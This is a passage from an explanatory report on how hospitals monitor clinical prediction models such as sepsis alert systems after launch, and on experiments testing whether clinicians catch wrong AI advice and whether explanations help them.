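While CHARTwatch was still running silently in Toronto, the hospital replaced its test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Troponin was one of the model's inputs, and the new, more sensitive test gave results on a different scale. Pou-Prom and colleagues noticed the change before launch and rescaled the new values. Without that correction, the model would have kept producing plausible scores from values on the wrong scale, and a nurse reviewing one alert at a time could hardly have noticed.

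### What there is to check

Model monitoring covers everything from input data to patient outcomes. There is no rule for who must do each part, but the arrangement below is common.

| Check | A fault it can catch | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Laboratory results stop arriving | IT staff and data engineers |
| Input distributions | Average troponin doubles overnight | Data scientists |
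| Alert volume | Daily alerts rise by half | Data scientists, with the staff who get the alerts |
| Discrimination | Patients who deteriorate no longer score higher than the rest | Data scientists |
| Calibration | Only 10% of patients given a 20% risk deteriorate | Data scientists |
| Subgroup performance | The model misses more cases among patients over 80 | Data scientists and the clinical lead |
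| Staff response | Nurses close most alerts unread | The clinical lead |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths do not fall | The governance committee |

Discrimination is how well the scores rank patients, which is what the comparison of eCART with NEWS measured. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the event happens. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, doubling all of a well-calibrated model's predicted risks would leave the ranking unchanged but make every prediction too high.

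Software can detect within minutes that a data feed has stopped. Accuracy takes much longer to check, because enough outcomes have to accumulate first. CHARTwatch sends about 78 alerts a month, of which about 27% are correct. With so few alerts, chance alone could move the monthly percentage of correct alerts between about 17% and 37%. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients would have about eight alerts a month, so a serious problem in that group could go unnoticed for a year or more.

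Alert volume is quicker to check but easy to misread. CHARTwatch sent no alerts on 56 of its first 584 days. Ward staff can't tell a day without alerts from a system failure, so the developers had the software email them whenever a script failed. They also wrote messages in advance to tell clinicians when the system was down and when it was working again. It was down for 52.5 hours in total, 32.5 of them unplanned.

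A committee usually decides what to do about a fault. In Toronto, a committee of physicians, nurses, an informatics specialist and the lead data scientist met weekly at first and later monthly. They reviewed sensitivity, positive predictive value, the number of alerts, outcomes in each risk group and how often nurses took vital signs after an alert. A hospital that has bought its model can usually change the alert threshold or turn the alerts off, but it depends on the vendor to change the model itself.

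### Duke: "we built it, we own it"

Duke's innovation team normally handed pilot projects over to the hospital's operational staff after 12 months, but it kept Sepsis Watch on the principle that "we built it, we own it" (Sendak and colleagues).

The team built two monitoring tools, each with its own web page. One checked that the connections to Epic's record system were working. The other showed daily and weekly counts and average values for the model's inputs and outputs. Counts are useful for detecting faults that barely change the average. If one ward in ten stopped sending lactate results, the average lactate might barely move, but the number of results would fall by about a tenth. Averages are better for detecting absurd values. The records used to train CHARTwatch included a body temperature of 6,932 °C, and one such reading among 1,000 normal ones would raise the average from 37 °C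 to about 44 °C.

The Sepsis Watch team had a 55-inch screen in its office that showed the live app on one side and summary measures of the model's output on the other. The screen kept the system in view after the team had moved on to other projects. During the six-month pilot, the system was available 99.34% of the time, so it was down for about 29 hours. The app was unavailable twice and went down once for planned maintenance. Another time, the data stopped updating, which is potentially worse because a nurse can see that an app is down but may not realise that its scores are old.

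The governance committee included leaders from emergency nursing, emergency medicine, hospital medicine, IT and the innovation team. It met monthly, discussed individual cases in which diagnosis or treatment had failed, and approved every change to the workflow and the app. Its weekly reports counted patients and tracked their treatment, but Sendak and colleagues do not list positive predictive value or missed cases among the metrics. The committee could therefore see each week whether patients were getting antibiotics on time, but not whether the model was still flagging the right patients.

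Duke also set up an external safety board of senior clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer. The chief nursing officer was presumably Duke's own, so "external" seems to mean outside the project rather than outside the hospital. Still, the board gave some oversight to people who had not built the system. They had less reason than the builders to think that it worked, though builders know best how a model can break.

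The clinical team set targets for improvement and talked openly about turning Sepsis Watch off if it missed them. Duke's one-page fact sheet for staff also said to stop using the model if clinicians raised concerns about its use, or if its performance got worse because the data or patients had changed. Duke does not appear to have published the targets, how much worse the performance would have to get, or who would make the final decision.

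### Drift, and the alerts Michigan switched off

A model's performance can drift slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. Staff would struggle to notice this change because it built up over most of a decade.

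The University of Michigan paused alerts from its Epic sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked the nurses' impression against data from Michigan and three other health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

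| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. If only patients without alerts had left, the share would have risen to 14% with no new alerts. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

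The study did not measure accuracy, and the extra alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 made many patients dangerously ill. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not treat a virus. Even an accurate alert can prompt the wrong treatment or come when staff have no time to deal with it.

Nurses' complaints prompted the pause, but Wong and colleagues do not say who at Michigan made the decision or whether any of the other three systems switched off their alerts. They argue that a hospital using such a model must be able to assess its alerts and disable them quickly. That requires someone on duty with the authority to do it, because a committee that meets monthly could have missed the whole first wave.

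### Why a good model can look worse after launch

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis without extra care, so its positive predictive value is 20%. After launch, clinicians treat the flagged patients early and prevent 10 of the 20 cases. The other 10 patients still develop sepsis, so the measured positive predictive value falls to 10%, even though the model has not changed and is working as the hospital intended.

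Measured sensitivity falls too. If another 20 patients develop sepsis without being flagged, the model's sensitivity before launch was 50%, or 20 of 40 cases. After launch it seems to catch only 10 of 30, or 33%. A data scientist who saw only these figures might retrain a useful model or recommend switching it off.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), shows in simulations how large the distortion can get. When the model led staff to treat an extra 16 patients in every 100, measured positive predictive value was about 65% too low and sensitivity about 40% too low. The error grows as the model becomes more successful. It does not affect the share of unflagged patients who stay well, as long as the model influences care only through its alerts.

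Alerts can also make a model appear to improve. Many studies count a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. Suppose an alert leads clinicians to do this for five more of the 100 flagged patients, whose organs are failing for some other reason. Those five now meet the definition of sepsis, so the measured positive predictive value rises from 20% to 25% even though the model has not changed.

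CHARTwatch's results show how hard it is to tell these effects apart. Its positive predictive value was expected to be 40%, but it was 31% in silent testing, when no clinician saw the alerts, and 27% in live use. Alerts that led to treatment could have lowered the live figure by preventing deterioration, but this would explain at most the drop from 31% to 27%.

These figures count moves to palliative care or to a ward area for sicker patients as deterioration. If only deaths and moves to intensive care count, the positive predictive value rose from 17% to 26% after launch. The model may have been flagging sicker patients during the pandemic, or the alerts may have led physicians to send more patients to intensive care, which would make the predictions come true.

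A model's discrimination can also fall because treatment is working. Suppose that, without preventive treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would deteriorate. A model that separates the two groups scores 0.66 for discrimination. The hospital then starts treating the high-risk patients. If treatment cuts the number of them who deteriorate from 30 to 15, the two groups' risks become more alike and the score drops to 0.56. If treatment harms them, so that 40 deteriorate instead of 30, the score rises to 0.70.

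van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a general version of this result for a simple case with two groups of patients and one treatment. The direction reverses if everyone used to be treated and the hospital uses the model to spare low-risk patients. So a change in discrimination cannot show whether a model is helping unless the hospital also knows whom it treated before.

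They reach a similar conclusion about calibration. If 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate both before and after launch, acting on the model has not changed their outcomes. A hospital that requires calibration to stay the same is therefore in effect requiring that the model not change outcomes.

The problem becomes more serious when a hospital retrains its model. The new data include many patients who looked very ill, triggered an alert, got treatment and recovered. A model trained on those records could learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them. The teams at Duke and in Toronto both call this an unsolved problem. The Toronto team is looking into other signs that a patient was at high risk, so that patients saved by treatment still count as high-risk in the training data.

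### Four ways to measure accuracy anyway

The most direct method is to withhold alerts from some patients at random and see what happens to them. Suppose Duke had done this for a tenth of its roughly seven high-risk patients a day. A year would have yielded about 255 patients, enough to estimate a positive predictive value of 20% to within about five percentage points. But if alerts prevent half of the cases they correctly predict, as in the example above, about 26 of those patients would have developed sepsis that an alert could have prevented.

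That is hard to justify once a hospital believes in its model, and may be impractical even when it has doubts. Four health systems that recently replaced their Epic sepsis model could not test the old and new versions silently side by side, because clinicians already depended on the alerts. A silent period before launch avoids this problem because nobody relies on the alerts yet, but it can't detect drift in later years.

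Randomising the threshold would withhold fewer alerts. If a hospital normally sends alerts at a score of 60, the software could randomly use 55 for some patients and 65 for others. Patients scoring between 55 and 65 would then get an alert or not by chance, while everyone above 65 would still get one. This is easier to defend, because reasonable clinicians could have chosen either threshold. However, it tests the model only on patients near the threshold, who may be few, and not on those with the highest scores, for whom a mistake matters most.

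Causal adjustment withholds nothing. It estimates how many events the model prevented and adds them back:

true positive predictive value = measured positive predictive value + (events prevented ÷ patients flagged)

In the first example, this gives 10% + 10/100, or 20%. Nobody can observe an event that did not happen, so Ansari and colleagues estimate the number of prevented events from how many more patients received treatment after launch and how well the treatment works. Suppose the hospital treated 40 patients before launch and 80 in a similar period afterwards, and treatment prevents the event in a quarter of the patients who get it. The model has then prevented 10 events among the 40 additional patients. If the hospital wrongly assumes that treatment works in 15% of patients, it will calculate 6 prevented events and a positive predictive value of 16%. If it assumes 35%, it will calculate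 14 prevented events and a positive predictive value of 24%.

Estimating the effect of treatment from hospital records has the same problem as the TREWS study. The patients being compared may differ in ways the analysis misses, and no test can rule that out. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, while Sepsis Watch produces a new one every hour. So far, the evidence that the method works comes only from simulations.

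Adding treatment to the model as an input can make its predictions worse. Treated patients tend to be sicker, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk and raise a patient's score just as her real risk is falling. Duke's model already used antibiotics and lactate tests as inputs.

Process measures are the cheapest option. A hospital can measure how soon patients get antibiotics or how often nurses take vital signs after an alert, as Duke and Toronto did. These measures quickly show whether staff are acting on the alerts, and no patient has to go without alerts to produce them. But they do not measure the model's accuracy. If a model flagged patients at random and staff gave every flagged patient antibiotics within an hour, the process measures would still be excellent.

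Tracking deaths has a similar weakness. Ansari and colleagues note that outcomes may fail to improve because clinicians ignore an accurate model or have no effective treatment to offer. Outcomes may also improve because of the season, they note. A hospital will usually need several of these measures, preferably with a baseline from a silent period before launch.

### Epic's sepsis model: checked after hundreds of hospitals had it

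Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It was a regression model with fixed weights, so every hospital got the same formula. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, they found that the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) and that about seven in eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis (a positive predictive value of 12%).

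Later studies found the model weaker than Epic's own tests had suggested, but they differed on how much weaker. Epic had reported discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays and found 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Because the results varied so much, the average is a poor guide to how the model would perform in any one hospital.

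One likely reason for the poor results is that the model, like Duke's, used antibiotics as an input, so some alerts came after a physician had already suspected sepsis. Studies that counted these alerts as successes would overstate how well the model worked in practice.

Epic defended its sepsis model in Scientific American by saying that outcomes improved with it. That could be true even if the model were inaccurate, so it does not answer the criticism of the model's accuracy. In November 2022 Epic released the second version, which each hospital can train on its own patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

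The first large outside test of the new version at several health systems came out more than three years later. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. All four had switched their alerts to the new version and kept the old one running in the background. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

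| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, but even at the best site, about three in four of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The researchers found no sign that the model was unusually inaccurate for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group.

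The sensitivity of 60% also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The new version is unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Of every 100 Michigan patients with sepsis, the model had usable scores for about 70 and caught 60% of those, or about 42.

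The live alerts may also have made the new version look more accurate by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version and the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. The study was not designed to show whether fewer patients died.

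According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Many hospitals were therefore relying on the weaker model four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released a replacement. Each hospital needs someone whose job is to read such studies and act on them, because publishing a bad result does not fix anything by itself.

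### How many hospitals check their models?

Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no system for catching faulty algorithms before they affect patients. Drugs need approval from a single regulator, but hospitals often have to test AI tools themselves. Stanford and Mount Sinai have hired teams that can build models and test the ones vendors sell, but most hospitals cannot afford such teams.

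The best-known figures come from a January 2025 study by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*, based on a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals surveyed, or 1,696, used predictive models built into their record systems, and 61% of those had tested models for accuracy on their own data (MedTech Dive). The other 660 or so did not report such a test. Only 44% had checked for bias (Healthcare Dive).

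Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger health system. So the hospitals least likely to test a model were often those that had bought it and had the least money to deal with its failures.

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) points out that the survey also covered models that handle billing and appointments. The 61% is therefore not specific to sepsis alerts. The hospitals also reported on their own practices. A hospital that tested a model once, before launch, may not have checked it since, so the share that monitors its models continuously could be much lower.

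Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the next round of the same survey for ASTP, the federal office for health technology policy, in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

Professional guidance recommends monitoring but leaves most of the details to hospitals. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining. Pou-Prom and colleagues found the principles useful but too general, and wanted explicit advice on silent testing and on what to do when a system goes down. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic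 group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. The guidance is voluntary, and one of its seven elements is continuing quality monitoring.

A small hospital without a data scientist can still do some of this monitoring. It can count its alerts every week, ask the nurses who receive them whether anything has changed, and have a clinician review the charts of 50 flagged patients every few months. Fifty charts are too few to distinguish a positive predictive value of 20% from one of 15%, but they are enough to show that a value advertised as 50% is really 20%.

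## Can clinicians tell when a prediction is wrong, and do explanations help?

When an intensive care nurse complained about false alerts, Kaiser Permanente replied that its care teams make the decisions. Leaving decisions to care teams protects patients from a model's errors only if the teams notice them.

### Two kinds of error

A clinician can err by following a wrong score, which is called automation bias, or by dismissing a correct one. Researchers often call a general reluctance to take a computer's advice "algorithm aversion". Reducing either mistake tends to increase the other. For example, a nurse who phones about every alert never dismisses a correct one, but she also passes on every false alarm. To judge how well clinicians review scores, researchers therefore have to see how they handle both correct and wrong ones.

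An intermediary who sees only the chart can make both errors. Suppose someone types a pulse of 72 into the record as 127. The model raises the patient's score, and a nurse who checks the chart will probably agree with it because she sees the same wrong number. A bedside nurse could take the pulse again. Now suppose a patient has just arrived and her chart has a few blood results and no notes. The model may flag her because of a real pattern in those results, but the nurse sees nothing alarming in the chart and dismisses the flag. Chart review works best when the chart contains information that the model did not use or that it processed incorrectly, as when the heart-failure coordinator dismissed a flag based on hospital stays for COVID-19.

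If an intermediary passes on a false alarm, the physician can examine the patient and correct the mistake. But at Duke, the emergency physician never learns of a true alarm that the intermediary dismisses. A nurse who reviews only high scores also cannot catch a patient whom the model has wrongly scored as low.

### What happened when researchers planted errors

When a model is used on real patients, it is hard to know which of its scores were wrong. Researchers have therefore mostly used vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients, and deliberately added errors to the predictions.

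*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment, run in August 2019, in which 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for patients in 17 vignettes. Five vignettes had no recommendation. The other 12 each included one that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of a machine-learning model. A third of these recommendations were bad. Five experts had already scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

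| Advice | Clinicians' mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| All advice, right and wrong | 0.356 |

Wrong advice lowered the score by about a sixth of a standard deviation, a small but statistically significant effect. Correct advice raised it by so little that the difference could be due to chance. The clinicians followed some wrong advice and dismissed some correct advice, and dismissing correct advice lowered their scores more. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have scored 0.667, almost double their actual score.

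Right advice added 0.027 and wrong advice took away 0.058, so, as a rough estimate, a model would have to be right more than about 68% of the time to help people who use it this way. The experiment's imaginary model was right 67% of the time, and its net effect was almost zero.

Each recommendation came with one of four explanations:

- none at all
- a placebo, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
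- a list of four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

With right advice, the explanation made no difference to accuracy. With wrong advice, clinicians' accuracy was 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebo, 0.327 with the rules and 0.262 with the feature list. Only the feature-list score was significantly below the unaided score. It was not significantly different from the score with no explanation, so the result does not show that feature lists make wrong advice more persuasive. The safer conclusion is that none of the explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice.

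*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested a different kind of fault, using a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital inpatients in 13 American states. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing a patient's acute respiratory failure. Each participant saw two vignettes without a model, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from the biased one. About half also saw image explanations of the predictions.

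| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy from 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations for biased models clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have revealed the bias, but clinicians still followed the predictions, mostly by diagnosing conditions that patients did not have (MDedge).

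Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they might have recovered more than half the loss or none of it. The loss is much more certain. If clinicians saw biased predictions for more than about one patient in five, and standard predictions without explanations for the rest, the harm would outweigh the benefit.

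### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Later studies have more closely resembled hospital work, especially the treatment of sepsis. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and vasopressors. The physician then saw a dose recommendation invented by the researchers and could revise the prescription. For two of the six patients, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low.

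The researchers also asked physicians whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76), or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion count as stopping them. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152), so about two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe.

That ratio would be worse in a hospital where unsafe advice is rare. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations, let 8 through, and stop about 275 safe ones. Some of those 275 decisions would be reasonable, since experts often disagree about doses in sepsis. But a hospital would learn very little about how often the model was wrong by counting how often physicians overruled it.

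In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where physicians looked when an AI recommended a dose. They got usable recordings from 19 physicians, half of those in the study. The screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the most influential inputs and the predicted change in mortality. Physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, mainly at the recommendation itself. The average number of looks at each explanation rose from 75 to 94, but this could be chance because there were so few physicians. They also did not look significantly more at the chart or monitor after unsafe advice. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew about the patient.

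### Bad advice that did little harm

Physicians can accept part of a model's advice and reject the rest. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used a real model that recommends fluids and vasopressors. On the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis, the model's plans looked better overall than the treatment physicians had given, but not in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

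The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians in late 2025. Each physician treated up to six patients, one of them without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

| What the physician saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have, by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
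| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice led physicians to significantly better choices than having no advice, although the single recommendation came close and did significantly better than the list of options to avoid. This is surprising because researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from a model's mistakes by making them think for themselves.

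Physicians shown a single recommendation had some automation bias. They chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, against 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the plan was poor. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose neighbouring plans, though this shift was not significant by itself. These plans, such as the same drug with slightly more or less fluid, were often good. A small adjustment can correct advice that is nearly right, but it would not help if the model had flagged sepsis in a patient who was bleeding.

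A few physicians said the advice made them reconsider the patient. One felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision; an emergency physician at Duke had felt the same way about the Sepsis Watch nurses. A wrong prediction can therefore improve care if it leads someone to reassess the patient, though only seven participants described anything like this.

The experiment varied the form of the advice but not the explanation. Several of the same researchers had studied a wider range of information in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026). They followed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while treating four complex sepsis patients, three of them with an AI display. The displays combined eight kinds of information, including a risk score, the patient's unusual features, what other clinicians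 had done for similar patients, and a recommended plan.

For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five physicians who saw this warning looked for more evidence, found a recent scan with no sign of the disease, and became more willing to give fluids. None of the six physicians who treated her without AI gave more than a litre. A list of the features she shared with similar patients, which is closer to an ordinary feature explanation, did not visibly influence any physician. Physicians can already see that a patient with sepsis has low blood pressure, but they may not have noticed what is unusual about that patient.

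The study describes how physicians reasoned, but the researchers did not measure whether their decisions were better. Giving more fluids may have been a mistake.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

An explanation might make clinicians say they trust a model, agree with it more often, or make more accurate decisions. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, a clinician agrees with 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so she makes 80 correct decisions. With explanations, she agrees with 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, so she makes 78 correct decisions. Her agreement with the model has risen from 80% to 94%, while her accuracy has fallen from 80% to 78%.

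In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for sepsis patients in vignettes. Seeing an AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with the doses of doctors who had no advice. When the recommendation came with a list of the most important inputs, the shift was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation did not make the advice more influential. The experiment measured agreement with the AI, but it could not show whether the shift was an improvement because there is no agreed correct dose.

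Doctors' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their behavior. They rated the explanations' usefulness at only about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. The physicians in the simulated ward gave higher ratings, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more. Similarly, Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians who said they were very familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful, yet those who reported the most familiarity chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who reported none.

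The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about one in six, at low risk of bias.

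| Kind of explanation | Stated trust or usefulness | Agreement with the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that most affected the result | No clear change (antidepressants) | No clear change (sepsis doses) | No gain with right advice, no rescue from wrong advice (antidepressants) |
| Expert prescribing rules | No clear change (antidepressants) | — | No clear change (antidepressants) |
| Highlighted parts of an image | High ratings from 97 clinicians in a survey | — | Small, uncertain gains (chest X-rays, brain scans) |
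| How an image would have to differ to change the result | Higher than with two other methods, among 118 non-experts | — | — |

The clearest positive effect in the table is on what participants said, and those participants were not clinicians. Information about the model as a whole may help accuracy as much as an explanation of one prediction. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants received a model's advice along with either its performance figures, the contribution of each feature, or similar examples. They detected about 60% to 62% of strep cases whichever they saw. Every group got some supporting information, so the comparison cannot show how well participants would have done with the prediction alone.

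### From the vignette to the ward

Participants in a vignette study know only what the vignette tells them about the patient. On a ward, a physician who doubts an alert can examine the patient, repeat a blood test, or wait an hour. This provides evidence the model did not have, which should make both errors less common. The London simulation allowed some of this, and participants could also ask for a second opinion. They did so in 40% of cases before the recommendation appeared and in 57% after an unsafe one. Participants stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, or 92% when those referred to a senior colleague are included.

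Colleagues can also pressure clinicians into accepting unsafe recommendations. For one unsafe recommendation per physician, the researcher playing the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had meant to stop the dose then allowed it. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, faced similar pressure from his charge nurse.

Clinicians on wards also lack some of the conditions that the experiments provided. The London physicians worked without being rushed or interrupted, while an emergency physician at Duke might take the nurse's call between two resuscitations. He may not have time to examine the patient, in which case he has to decide from a description, as he would with a vignette.

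Whether clinicians catch errors also depends on how obvious and how common the errors are. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses, which they acknowledge may have made physicians look better at catching errors than they are. By contrast, Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong advice about a skin problem. In the experiments that planted errors, between a third and a half of the advice was faulty. A physician who meets one bad recommendation in 100 may be much less watchful. If four in five sepsis alerts are false, however, staff expect the next one to be false too, and the greater danger is probably that they will dismiss a true alert.

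Following an alert also commits a clinician to less than following a recommendation for a drug or dose. A physician who examines a patient because of a false sepsis alert loses a few minutes, and the examination may reveal the mistake. The losses in the vignettes therefore probably overstate the harm from a false alert, unless staff go straight from the alert to treatment, as the charge nurse in Nevada wanted to.

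The participants in these experiments diagnosed patients or chose treatments. None of the experiments tested intermediaries, such as rapid response nurses, who decide whether to interrupt someone else about an alert. Vignettes may reflect these nurses' work more closely than physicians' work, because the nurses work from written records. Researchers could give them real charts with correct and incorrect alerts, with and without explanations, and count how many of each they passed on.

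### Do experienced users learn a model's habits?

Participants in an experiment use a model for half an hour, but a nurse who uses one for a year may learn that it gives too much weight to a fast pulse after surgery, or that it is usually right about elderly patients with confusion. If so, the experiments underestimate how well reviewers can judge predictions once they have experience with a model. Jacobs and colleagues deliberately prevented this learning by telling participants that each recommendation came from a different model.

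There is some evidence from Duke that clinicians learn as they use a model. Sendak and colleagues, who built Sepsis Watch, thought that clinicians may have trusted it too much at first and adjusted over time, but they did not measure how many wrong alerts clinicians caught early and late in the pilot. General experience with AI does not seem to help much. In the London simulation, it had no detectable effect on whether physicians stopped unsafe advice, and antidepressant prescribers who were more familiar with machine learning were slightly less accurate and more confident. Neither study tested familiarity with one particular model, which a nurse might still gain on the job.

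A nurse has to see many alerts to learn where a model tends to be wrong. Suppose 20% of a model's alerts are right in general, but its alerts about patients who have just had surgery are almost never right. After seeing 14 false alerts about these patients, a nurse has fairly good reason to suspect them, since a run of 14 would happen only about 4% of the time if they were as reliable as the rest. If one alert in ten is about a patient who has just had surgery, she needs about 140 alerts to see 14 of them. At Duke, with three or four high-risk patients a shift, that would take about 40 shifts. A San Diego nurse who received 1.65 alerts a month would need about seven years.

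She would also need to find out what happened to each patient. Nurses who pass a patient on may never hear the outcome, and they have even less reason to follow up on an alert they dismissed. Successful treatment can also make a correct alert look wrong by preventing the predicted event, which distorts a model's measured accuracy in the same way. Without feedback, a nurse can more easily learn how often her calls annoy physicians than how often the model is right.

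Some of what users learn is also too crude to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Staff with alarm fatigue, for example, respond less to true and false alerts alike. Even an accurate lesson can go out of date. When four health systems replaced Epic's first sepsis model with the second, a nurse who had learned to discount the old alerts would have had to learn how far to trust the new ones.

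## What explanation does each role need?

Emergency physicians at Duke sometimes asked the nurse on the phone why Sepsis Watch had flagged a patient who did not look septic to them. She could not tell them, because the model produced scores without explanations and she knew only the colour of the patient's card. The physicians never saw the app, and some seem to have assumed that she had more information. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that physicians needed to understand that the nurses did not have "all the bits of information" behind a red or black card.

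A physician who asks why a score is high may want to know which of the patient's data raised it, and may also be asking how someone with normal vital signs can be at high risk. The model predicts what will happen over the next four hours, so a patient can be at high risk while their vital signs are still normal. Another nurse thought people missed this point most often. She said physicians would decline to treat a patient who looked stable, when the purpose was to catch patients while they still looked stable. One sentence explaining what the model predicts would answer this question for every patient. Only the question about the patient's own data needs a local explanation, which Duke had decided not to provide.

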